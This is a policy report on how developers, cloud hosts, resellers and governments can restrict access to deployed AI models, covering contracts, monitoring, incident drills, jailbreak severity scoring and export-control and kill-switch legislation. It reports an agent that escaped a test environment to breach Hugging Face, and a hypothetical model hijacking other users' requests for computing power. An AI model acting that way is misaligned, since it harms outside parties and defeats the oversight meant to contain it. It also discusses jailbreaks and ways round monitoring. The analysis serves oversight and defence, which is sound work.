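When several hosts serve the same model, the time to restrict it is however long the slowest host takes. If Anthropic closed a model in 5 minutes, Amazon in 40 and Google in 90, people could keep using it through Google for 90 minutes.

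Some customers would be switched between hosts automatically. Vercel runs a *gateway*, software that connects apps to models from many providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway vs OpenAI API direct* reports that 3.5% of requests across its gateway succeed only because it retries them with a second provider. If a developer closes a model at one cloud and leaves it open at another, a gateway may treat the closure as an ordinary failure and send the traffic to the open one. The developer should therefore contact every host at the same time, and have the names and phone numbers ready.

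### What Google's contract gives the developer

A contract can let a developer see more of how customers use its models. For example, Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* covers models that Google designates as "Advanced AI". Customers must accept it to use these models, unless Google agrees otherwise in writing. By accepting, they instruct Google to store their prompts and the model's answers outside their own account for up to 30 days. Google may check this data with automated tools and, if necessary, have authorised staff read it, but only to make sure that people use the model safely and within the rules.

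According to Google Cloud, the designated models include every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Anthropic also requires customers using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let Google share the data with it, so that Anthropic can look for misuse itself. Anthropic can't rely on having the same record for its other models. The addendum covers Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5 and their successors only when a customer has turned on the extra access from Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Projects approved for zero data retention are entirely exempt.

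The duties also extend to resale. A reseller must put equivalent obligations into its contracts with customers who haven't accepted Google's own terms, and must give Google and its affiliates rights they can enforce directly against those customers. Anthropic has its own commercial terms for people who use Claude on Google's platform, but a contractual right doesn't let it switch off a user's Google account.

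The addendum contains no suspension procedure, but Google Cloud's description of its abuse monitoring outlines one. Staff may assess flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening, Google may suspend or end access to its AI platform or to Google Cloud services. This gives Google a lot of discretion, and a hospital that keeps its records on Google Cloud could lose access to them as well as to the model. The description also sets no deadline for Google to act on a developer's warning, so a developer should try to get one into its own agreement with Google.

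Google must give 30 days' notice before it designates an existing, generally available feature as Advanced AI. It therefore can't use the addendum to start keeping records of an older model immediately, even if researchers have just found that the model is dangerous.

### Apps built on a model

An app normally sends all its users' requests under one account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI handles apps whose GPT-5 requests look dangerous, currently in biology and chemistry. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. A tutoring app with 50,000 students could therefore lose access because of a few of them.

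The app can avoid this by attaching a *safety identifier* to each request, a code that identifies the same end user across requests. The app can create the code by hashing the user's email address, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the address. OpenAI can then block one student without blocking the other 49,999.

OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. They don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so an app that offers both chat and voice has to send the same identifier separately to each. OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, but an app could readmit a student blocked by mistake by issuing a new one. An attacker who opened a second account would also get a new identifier, and OpenAI relies on the app to stop blocked people from opening new accounts.

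As a milder measure, OpenAI can hold back a streamed answer while it runs extra checks. The user waits longer, but sees none of an answer that fails. Without the delay, part of that answer could reach the user before a classifier cut it off. For suspicious cybersecurity traffic, OpenAI may temporarily revoke an organisation's access to the models concerned.

### Resellers and OpenAI's approval rule

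A reseller sells access to the model itself. Its gateway holds the key issued by the developer and gives each customer a different one. Companies use the same arrangement internally. Workato's *Model Gateway*, for example, lets an administrator issue and revoke keys for each team without sharing the AI provider's credentials. The operator of a gateway can therefore cut off a single customer or team, but the developer can't, because all the requests reach it under one key. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (DoNews, 2026, in Chinese) points out that OpenAI can then act only against the whole key, which is unfair to the reseller's honest customers.

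OpenAI has responded by vetting resellers. Its *Usage policies* (2026) require prior review and approval for anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform" or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An app doesn't need approval merely because a model powers its features. The rule took effect on November 20, according to the *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

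EconoTimes reports that approved partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. They must also coordinate bans, so that a user banned by one partner can't move to another, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026). Coordinating bans is the most useful requirement for revocation and probably the hardest to meet. Two resellers can recognise the same person only if they hold matching information, such as a verified email address or a payment card. Huxiu describes a reseller called b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, that has more than two million users and lets them sign in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Under these requirements, b.ai would have to change its business drastically or stop selling OpenAI's models.

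The rule won't directly affect resellers who never ask for approval. Some of them draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. If a reseller has 200 accounts and OpenAI finds 150, the customers will hardly notice. Resellers may also lie about what they sell. Huxiu cites an audit in which 45.83% of "fingerprint" tests, which try to identify a model from its answers, failed to confirm that the reseller was serving the advertised model. The sample may have been small, since 11 failures in 24 tests would give that percentage. But the result suggests that a developer can't rely on resellers' listings to find where a withdrawn model is still available.

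### Claude inside government networks

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued in court about whether the company could disable Claude on military systems. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

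Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, told a court that month that the company had no back door or remote "kill switch", according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). The executive said staff could not log into a military system to change or disable the model, could not read what military users typed, and could send updates only if both the government and its cloud provider approved. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic told an appeals court much the same, and added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

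The government's lawyer, Hamilton, answered that Anthropic might manipulate a future update to interfere with military operations. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that he did not dispute that the company had no control over a model already in place. So the two sides disagreed mainly about future updates. Approval and testing make sabotage harder, but tests of any developer's model can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

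The courts reached different results under different laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" back-door access and that the government had backed away from its claim to the contrary. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court ruled the designation unlawful. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The 2–1 majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That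 holding is compatible with Anthropic having no back-door access, because a customer can distrust a supplier's future updates without believing the supplier can reach the current model.

The California order also describes what Anthropic gave up with Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users. Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring system can't block anything. Anthropic's usage restrictions there are purely contractual. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025, so the commercial safeguards applied to the agency. The model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

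If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it could warn the government and offer a corrected version, but the old one would keep running until the government acted, which might take a while. When the department itself decided to remove Anthropic's products, it gave its staff up to 180 days to do so.

### Weights held by customers

A company that runs a model on its own computers may not need any cooperation from the developer. The developer can stop supplying new versions, end the licence, ask the company to delete its copy and go to court if it refuses, but none of these steps would stop the model the same day.

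A developer could keep some control by delivering the weights in encrypted form. The customer's machines would need a key from the developer to run the model, and the key would expire after, say, 24 hours. If the developer didn't renew it, the model would stop within a day. The customer's machines would have to erase the old key and the decrypted weights when the key expired, so the design depends on protected hardware. Ansari notes that Nvidia already documents such protection for its H100 and B200 chips.

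This would be a kill switch, though, and customers who want their own copy often want it so that nobody else can turn it off. A military is unlikely to accept a model that stops working when it loses contact with its developer. A bank might accept it, perhaps with a longer renewal period to allow for network failures.

### Checking that a partner has complied

When a partner reports that it has withdrawn a model, the developer can start by trying to use it. Its staff should send test requests through every region and endpoint they can find, from accounts that the partner doesn't know are theirs. A few tests can easily miss servers that still run the model. If each test reaches a random server and 1% of servers still run the model, 100 tests have a 37% chance of finding nothing, and 300 tests have a 5% chance. The developer should also run tests from accounts that are supposed to keep access,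 to check that they haven't been blocked too. Because a partner could leave the model running under another name, some tests should compare the answers with known answers from the withdrawn model.

Records can show how long the restriction took, which tests run afterwards can't. All four companies in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) measure the amount of text in each request for billing. If a developer ordered a withdrawal at 9:00 and the partner's records show the last successful request at 9:34, the delay was 34 minutes. But the developer needs a right to see those records. On Google's platform, the optional logs of requests to partners' models go into a database table that the customer owns. The developer also has to rely on whoever keeps the records to keep them accurately. Ansari cautions that regional logs show where a host received and routed a request, not which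 hardware ran the model.

Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake. Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that Claude produces before an answer, and the signatures work across its own API, Amazon's and Google's. If a customer sends a signed block back, Anthropic's system can verify that Claude wrote it. If somebody handed over a conversation that clearly took place after a ban, the signatures could help expose a host that was still serving Claude, but they can't show that no such conversations exist.

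*Attestation* goes further by running the model in a sealed-off part of the hardware, which issues a signed statement of exactly which software and model it has loaded. An outsider can check the statement without trusting the host, and could therefore detect that a customer had secretly fine-tuned the model to remove its restrictions. Ansari estimates that attestation is two to three years from practical use for hosted models, because Google, Amazon and Nvidia offer the underlying hardware protection but none of the four companies exposes it through its model API. Even then, attestation would show only what one machine was running, not whether the host had another copy elsewhere. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer are roughly five to ten years away, because they need far too much computing power for large models.

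### Hosts that refuse

All these checks work best on a partner that intends to comply but might make mistakes. Ansari rated the survey's 20 methods against adversaries in four roles, including the host, at three levels of capability. The "off-switch" category includes slowing, suspending and ending a customer's access and retiring a model. Ansari considers it deployable today with a cooperative host, although all four companies have implemented it only partly. Against an uncooperative host, Ansari rates it adequate at the lowest level, partial at the middle level and inadequate if the host is a state.

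Ansari rated none of the 20 methods adequate against a state acting as host. Three were partial (attestation, signatures and rate limits) and the other 17 inadequate. The methods fall short because a state can run the model on its own servers, where the developer's filters, quotas and account bans don't apply. Rate limits count as partial because even such a state may need a commercial platform to serve the model on a large scale. That rating seems generous, since a government with the weights and enough chips wouldn't need a commercial platform.

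These are one researcher's judgements, and Ansari chose the more pessimistic rating in doubtful cases. But software seems unlikely to do much better against a government that owns the building, the chips and a copy of the weights. A developer has the most say before it hands over the weights, when it can still insist on expiring keys, access to records and a named person who will answer the phone.

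## Who decides, on what trigger, and how the response is rehearsed

A well-prepared host can deploy a restriction to its own servers within minutes, but people often take much longer to notice a problem and agree on what to do. Users had the sycophantic GPT-4o for about two days before OpenAI acted, and Microsoft took 50 days to cut off the Israeli military unit. O'Brien and colleagues adapt a four-stage process from cybersecurity to speed up detection and decision-making. The table follows their outline and adds saved evidence.

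| Stage | Who acts | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Security or trust and safety staff, with lawyers, product teams and outside experts | Backing from senior managers |
| Monitoring | Analysts, ideally on duty around the clock | Logs, thresholds for alerts, a route to someone who can decide |
| Execution | An incident leader and engineers | Authority to restrict, deputies, tested switches, contacts at partners and agencies |
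| Recovery | Engineers, outside testers and senior managers | Saved evidence, a ranked list of customers to contact, a standard for restoring access |

### Who can act at 3 a.m.

In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of answers are unrelated to the question, rising to about 30% an hour later. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. By 5 a.m., the team on duty concludes that there was a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down completely.

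The leader could do this because the plan already specified who decides when senior people are unavailable. A company should name the person who can order each kind of restriction and at least two deputies, and specify how long to wait for an answer before trying the next person. It makes sense to require more authority for larger restrictions. An analyst might ban accounts without approval, while withdrawing a model from everyone would need the incident leader's approval.

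O'Brien and colleagues also describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line. Amazon gave its customer service staff a similar power to pull faulty products from sale. An AI company could let any analyst on duty impose a short, narrow restriction but require a second person to extend it.

Some restrictions have to be automatic, because a pathogen design has already left the system by the time a person reads it. But automatic triggers need careful calibration. In the antiviral scenario, the limit is 3% of answers marked unsatisfactory, and people see only about a tenth of the bad answers because software uses the rest. If the limit counted all answers, users could mark at most 1.5% as unsatisfactory in the first hour, so it wouldn't trip until the problem had doubled. If it counted only answers that people read, it would trip in the first hour even if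 just a quarter of those who got a bad answer complained.

A useful threshold specifies both the triggering evidence and the response. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, if there were clear evidence that somebody was using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company would call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to safety-critical customers, and give everyone else the previous generation. The researchers recommend low thresholds for mild measures, such as filtering, and high ones for shutdown. Staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them.

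Investigators may want to leave an attacker's access open for a while to learn who the attacker is. This is reasonable only if somebody is watching the attacker and can stop them before serious harm occurs.

### Finding the worst cases and keeping the evidence

Analysts need a way to rank alerts, and Anthropic's monitoring gives them one. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It reports what kind of harm might be involved and gives a priority score for human review (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). On Fable 5, these self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, they have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

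Because most conversations are harmless, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces so many false alarms that a reviewer without a good priority score might take days to reach a harmful conversation. The assessment also comes after the model has answered, so it can lead to a ban but can't block that answer.

Responders should save evidence before they change anything, because a rollback can make a fault impossible to reproduce. They need the prompts and answers, the versions of the model and its classifiers, the flag rules in force, and the time of each decision. For customers with zero data retention, the prompts may not have been stored. Recording observations separately from suspected causes also helps. Cloudflare's engineers lost time in November 2025 because they suspected an attack.

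O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the company notify safety-critical customers first, such as the makers of mental health apps, and discuss replacements with them. They suggest an email and a public notice for individual subscribers. They also set an extremely high bar for restoring a model found capable of causing a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved.

Anthropic followed part of this pattern after incidents in testing, where no customer's access was at stake. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made over the following month, while its full analysis was still under way, and announces plans for an independent review with the evaluation group METR. This order seems right, since a company shouldn't need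 a complete explanation before fixing known weaknesses.

### Scoring a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure severity. On June 30, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Soon afterwards it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In late November, the published version was still an early draft.

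| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

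The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

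On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything it unlocked. Officials who thought it gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities would have scored it much higher. Using the scale would have focused both sides on a question they could test, though it wouldn't have settled the argument.

If jailbreaks are scored against existing tools, companies whose models can all help with the same attack can each point to the others and score their own jailbreak at zero, although the attack is still dangerous. The discoverability score can also change suddenly if a secret technique leaks. Responders should therefore prepare a restriction for any jailbreak that would be severe if it became public.

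For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic sets no deadline for confirming the severity and doesn't say whether the mitigations would include withdrawing access. It also promises to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, again without a deadline.

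The company said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, anybody can report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, but the company doesn't pay for reports and has no equivalent channel for biology. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so a researcher who finds one may have nowhere to report it.

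### What companies have committed to

AI companies' published policies deal mainly with whether a model is safe to release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies as of December 2025. Nine, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, contain conditions for halting deployment if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards are ready. The policies of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Such a condition could apply to a model already in use, but it is a poor substitute for a plan to restrict access quickly.

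The companies' wording varies in strength. OpenAI said that it does not deploy models with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't mitigate. xAI said that it "may" use its thresholds and procedures, which leaves it free not to use them.

Anthropic has rewritten its policy since that comparison. An older version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The July version (Anthropic, 2026) has no section with that title and is organised around safety goals and risk reports. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this doesn't oblige it to pause. In 2024 Anthropic also described plans to patch new jailbreaks rapidly, and to adjust the model's instructions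 if a patch wasn't ready, but it called these plans non-binding.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging severity and alerting the right teams. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Response teams investigate and, "if necessary", act to contain the incident. The framework's section on incidents sets no time limit for restricting access. OpenAI is rewriting its separate *Preparedness Framework*, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

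A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press criticised Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for lacking detailed, actionable plans for incidents after release. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described more of their process, but neither Anthropic's jailbreak promise nor OpenAI's framework specifies a response time in minutes that outsiders could hold the company to.

### When a broad cut is worth its cost

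A broad cut is better than a narrow one when the extra harm it prevents exceeds the cost to the extra legitimate users it removes. Both amounts are uncertain, so responders have to compare averages:

```
cut broadly if
  chance the threat is real × average harm if real × extra share prevented
  > cost to the extra legitimate users
```

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that could help criminals attack banks. The host can ban a few thousand suspicious accounts, or withdraw the model from about a million users for six hours. All the numbers here are invented:

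| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the report is right | 10% |
| Harm over six hours if it is right | 90% chance of $10 million, 10% chance of $1 billion |
| Share of harm prevented by the narrow cut | 60% |
| Share of harm prevented by the broad cut | 95% |
| Cost to each legitimate user | $0.50 an hour |

If the report is right, the average harm is $109 million (0.9 × $10 million + 0.1 × $1 billion), and the broad cut prevents an extra 35% of it. The report has a 10% chance of being right, so the expected benefit is 0.10 × $109 million × 0.35, or about $3.8 million. The broad cut costs legitimate users $3 million, so it is slightly better if the report has at least an 8% chance of being right.

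This result depends almost entirely on the unlikely disaster. If $10 million were the only possible harm, the broad cut would prevent about $350,000 of expected harm and would clearly not be worth it. Responders who consider only the most likely outcome will therefore tend to act too late.

The host can do much better if it can check the report quickly. Suppose staff need one hour to find out for certain whether the report is right. The host cuts access for that hour, which costs users $500,000, and continues for the other five hours only if the report is right. Those five hours would cost $2.5 million, but the report has only a 10% chance of being right, so the expected total is $750,000. This gives the same protection as a fixed six-hour cut at a quarter of the expected cost. Real checks are less certain, but a short broad cut followed by a narrower one will often be the best choice.

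The 50 cents is also an average, and a hospital could lose far more. If 1,000 essential customers accounted for half the total cost, exempting them would halve the cost of the broad cut, provided attackers weren't using their accounts. Companies can estimate these costs in advance from their own records, so they only have to guess about the threat during an emergency.

### Rehearsing the response

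During an outage, cloud operators usually put one person in charge. That person assigns work and makes decisions but doesn't do the repairs, and someone else writes to customers. A rota sets who is on call, with a backup in case the first person doesn't answer. An AI company also needs misuse experts on that rota, since a network engineer may not be able to tell a dangerous biology answer from a textbook one.

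Operators also practise *fault injection*, which means breaking something on purpose to see whether the system and its staff can cope. Netflix's Chaos Monkey software, for example, shuts down the company's own servers at random. An AI company could disconnect a test cell's control plane and then try to remove a customer from the cell, or block the commander's login halfway through an exercise.

A timed drill tests the whole response. The organisers might send in a fake jailbreak report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, with some test accounts playing the attackers and others playing a hospital and ordinary customers. They would time each part of the response, from detection until the last running job ends, and count how many attacker accounts kept access and how many other accounts lost it. An observer should be ready to stop the drill before staff restrict real customers' access.

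A few successful drills prove very little. If a company has run n independent drills without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

```
highest plausible failure rate = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Drills in a year, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 52 | 6% |

Few companies would wake their staff for a drill every week, but they could test the switches automatically each week and hold full drills every few months. Full drills are useful mainly because they reveal mistakes.

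OpenAI says it can stop a model's output on its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). This is a stated capability, not a drill result, and it doesn't cover customers' access. It also excludes the time people take to notice the problem and decide what to do.

### Will commercial pressure delay the decision?

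Even a well-rehearsed company may hesitate to withdraw a profitable model. In the bank example, cutting access briefly and then checking prevents an expected $3.8 million of harm and costs users $750,000. Suppose it also costs the company $500,000 in refunds and lost customers. Suppose too that the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from an attack, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Acting would then save the company $380,000 but cost it $500,000, so it would be better off waiting, although everyone else would be much worse off. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company may expect open models to catch up soon, which would make its sacrifice less useful.

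Companies do sometimes accept large costs for safety. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But no customers depended on an unfinished training run or an unreleased model. When xAI restricted Grok's image tools in January, it let paying subscribers keep making sexualised images for another five days. One would expect this if money were the reason, though it doesn't prove that it was.

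Contracts can reduce the pressure to keep a dangerous model available. O'Brien and colleagues recommend telling customers in advance that the company may restrict a model, and agreeing on compensation. Uptime guarantees should have exceptions for emergencies, or the company may feel forced to restore a dangerous model to avoid breaking them. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that AI companies could pool the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners do for large losses through mutual insurance clubs. Such a club would need rules against free riding. It should probably also refuse to pay members that skipped safety tests, since insurance could otherwise make them more careless about what they release.

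The person in the company who orders an emergency restriction shouldn't have a sales target. Senior managers will still want the power to overrule that person, and sometimes they will be right to use it. When they do, they should have to record the time and their reasons in writing, so that reviewers can later see how long the company waited and why.

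## Laws and orders that reach a running model

Sometimes a government, rather than the company, decides to restrict access to a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department did this under export control law, which usually covers chips, machines and technical information leaving the country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Members of Congress have since proposed a law written for deployed models, and the European Union's powers over them took effect in August.

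### The two grounds for the June letter

Commerce usually publishes a new export rule and takes comments on it. An is-informed letter avoids the delay of that process and goes privately to the company. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Each of those letters affected a few customers, while the one sent to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

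Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an export control expert cited by the Miami Herald. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

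The military-intelligence rule matches officials' stated fears, but it is a poor basis for such a broad order. A risk from Chinese spies might justify barring customers in China, but it hardly justifies cutting off a Canadian nurse. The emerging-technology power isn't limited to particular countries. However, export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify any item for which the Claude models were needed.

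Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress that the letter had no interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Skipping this review saves time in an emergency, but it also leaves out the people most likely to ask whether a narrower order would be enough.

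### Is using a model remotely an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control:

| What Commerce controls | Who loses access | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who ask for them | Arguably, if an answer is information needed to use a controlled item |
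| Any use of the model | All foreigners | Doubtful |

The letter restricted all use, not only dangerous answers. A rule about dangerous answers would have been the easiest for Anthropic to apply to the public, since its classifiers act on what people ask and not on who they are, but officials had just lost confidence in those classifiers.

This contradicted Commerce's earlier position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that letting someone use software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website at the end of June.

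The "deemed export" rule covers foreigners inside the United States only if they receive technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives neither, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that being able to access technology doesn't count as a release of it.

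Commerce could reply that access lets people copy the model's abilities through *distillation*, that is, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this. However, the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code isn't a release despite that risk, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make every answer one.

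The case against the order therefore looks strong as applied to ordinary users and much weaker as applied to foreign employees who work with the weights. Sanctions law might not have given the government a better basis. Some US sanctions on Russia cover cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

Five months before the letter, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to fill the gap by letting Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Several supporters said during the debate that existing law didn't clearly cover remote access, which weakens Commerce's claim that it already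 had the power in June.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, covers any "foreign person" who reaches a controlled item over a network from somewhere else, if Commerce decides that the item's use could pose a serious risk. A French engineer in Boston using a server in Virginia would fit that definition, although a cosponsor told the House that the bill concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill would remove Commerce's biggest legal problem, but Commerce would still have to show that a model is a controlled item. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending on June 30, according to Mayer Brown.

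### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model's output was protected informational material.

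Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so Legion regained access to the model it had sued over. No court seems to have ruled on whether the order was legal. Courts often dismiss a case once the government drops the disputed order, though Legion could argue that its case should continue because Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement. Without a ruling, the next company to receive such a letter will have little more guidance than Anthropic had in deciding whether to obey it.

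Kessler has suggested there could be more. The president's executive order of June 2 created a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if a company didn't volunteer, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal".

### The breach at Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been running an internal test in which it instructed models to look for advanced ways to break into systems. The agent escaped the test environment and compromised Hugging Face's real infrastructure. At least one of the models involved was unreleased.

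Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites both the breach and the June order as reasons for the bill, and describes Commerce as having had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models.

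### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the powers to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Lieu's office published the text in a version dated July 13.

A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

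The cost test would change with the price of chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

```
10^26 operations / (4 × 10^14 per second) = 69 million chip-hours
69 million hours × $2 = about $139 million
```

A model trained with 10^26 operations would be covered at that price. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, training the same model would cost $69 million and the model would fall outside the bill, though it would be just as dangerous. The revenue test could also miss a newly released model, which may have earned nothing in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old when Commerce acted, so its coverage would have depended on whether CISA counted the Claude family as one technology or each model separately.

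The definition could also cover cloud partners, since it includes companies that operate a system incorporating the model. Amazon might therefore need its own off switch for Claude if it earned enough from selling the model.

### Four required capabilities

CISA would have to require each covered company to be able to:

- stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the government has identified as risky
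- shut the system down

Suspending particular accounts or uses is selective revocation, so the bill goes further than its name suggests. The risk of a serious incident can justify a suspension, as can the risk of a breach of the law or the company's own terms. Most large hosts can already ban an account, but recognising a pattern of use across thousands of accounts is harder. The bill doesn't define how specific a pattern must be.

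CISA would also have to consider requiring graduated responses to a credible risk of an incident, though it could decide to require none of them. These include slowing the model or its users, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", much like the approach of O'Brien and colleagues. CISA would have to weigh the danger of a restriction disrupting critical infrastructure, but nothing obliges companies to keep a list of hospitals or power companies that should stay online.

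The bill sets no time limit for carrying out a restriction and doesn't require drills. CISA's binding rules would be due after 90 days, but its voluntary shutdown standards, which might explain how to carry out a shutdown well, would not be due until after 180 days.

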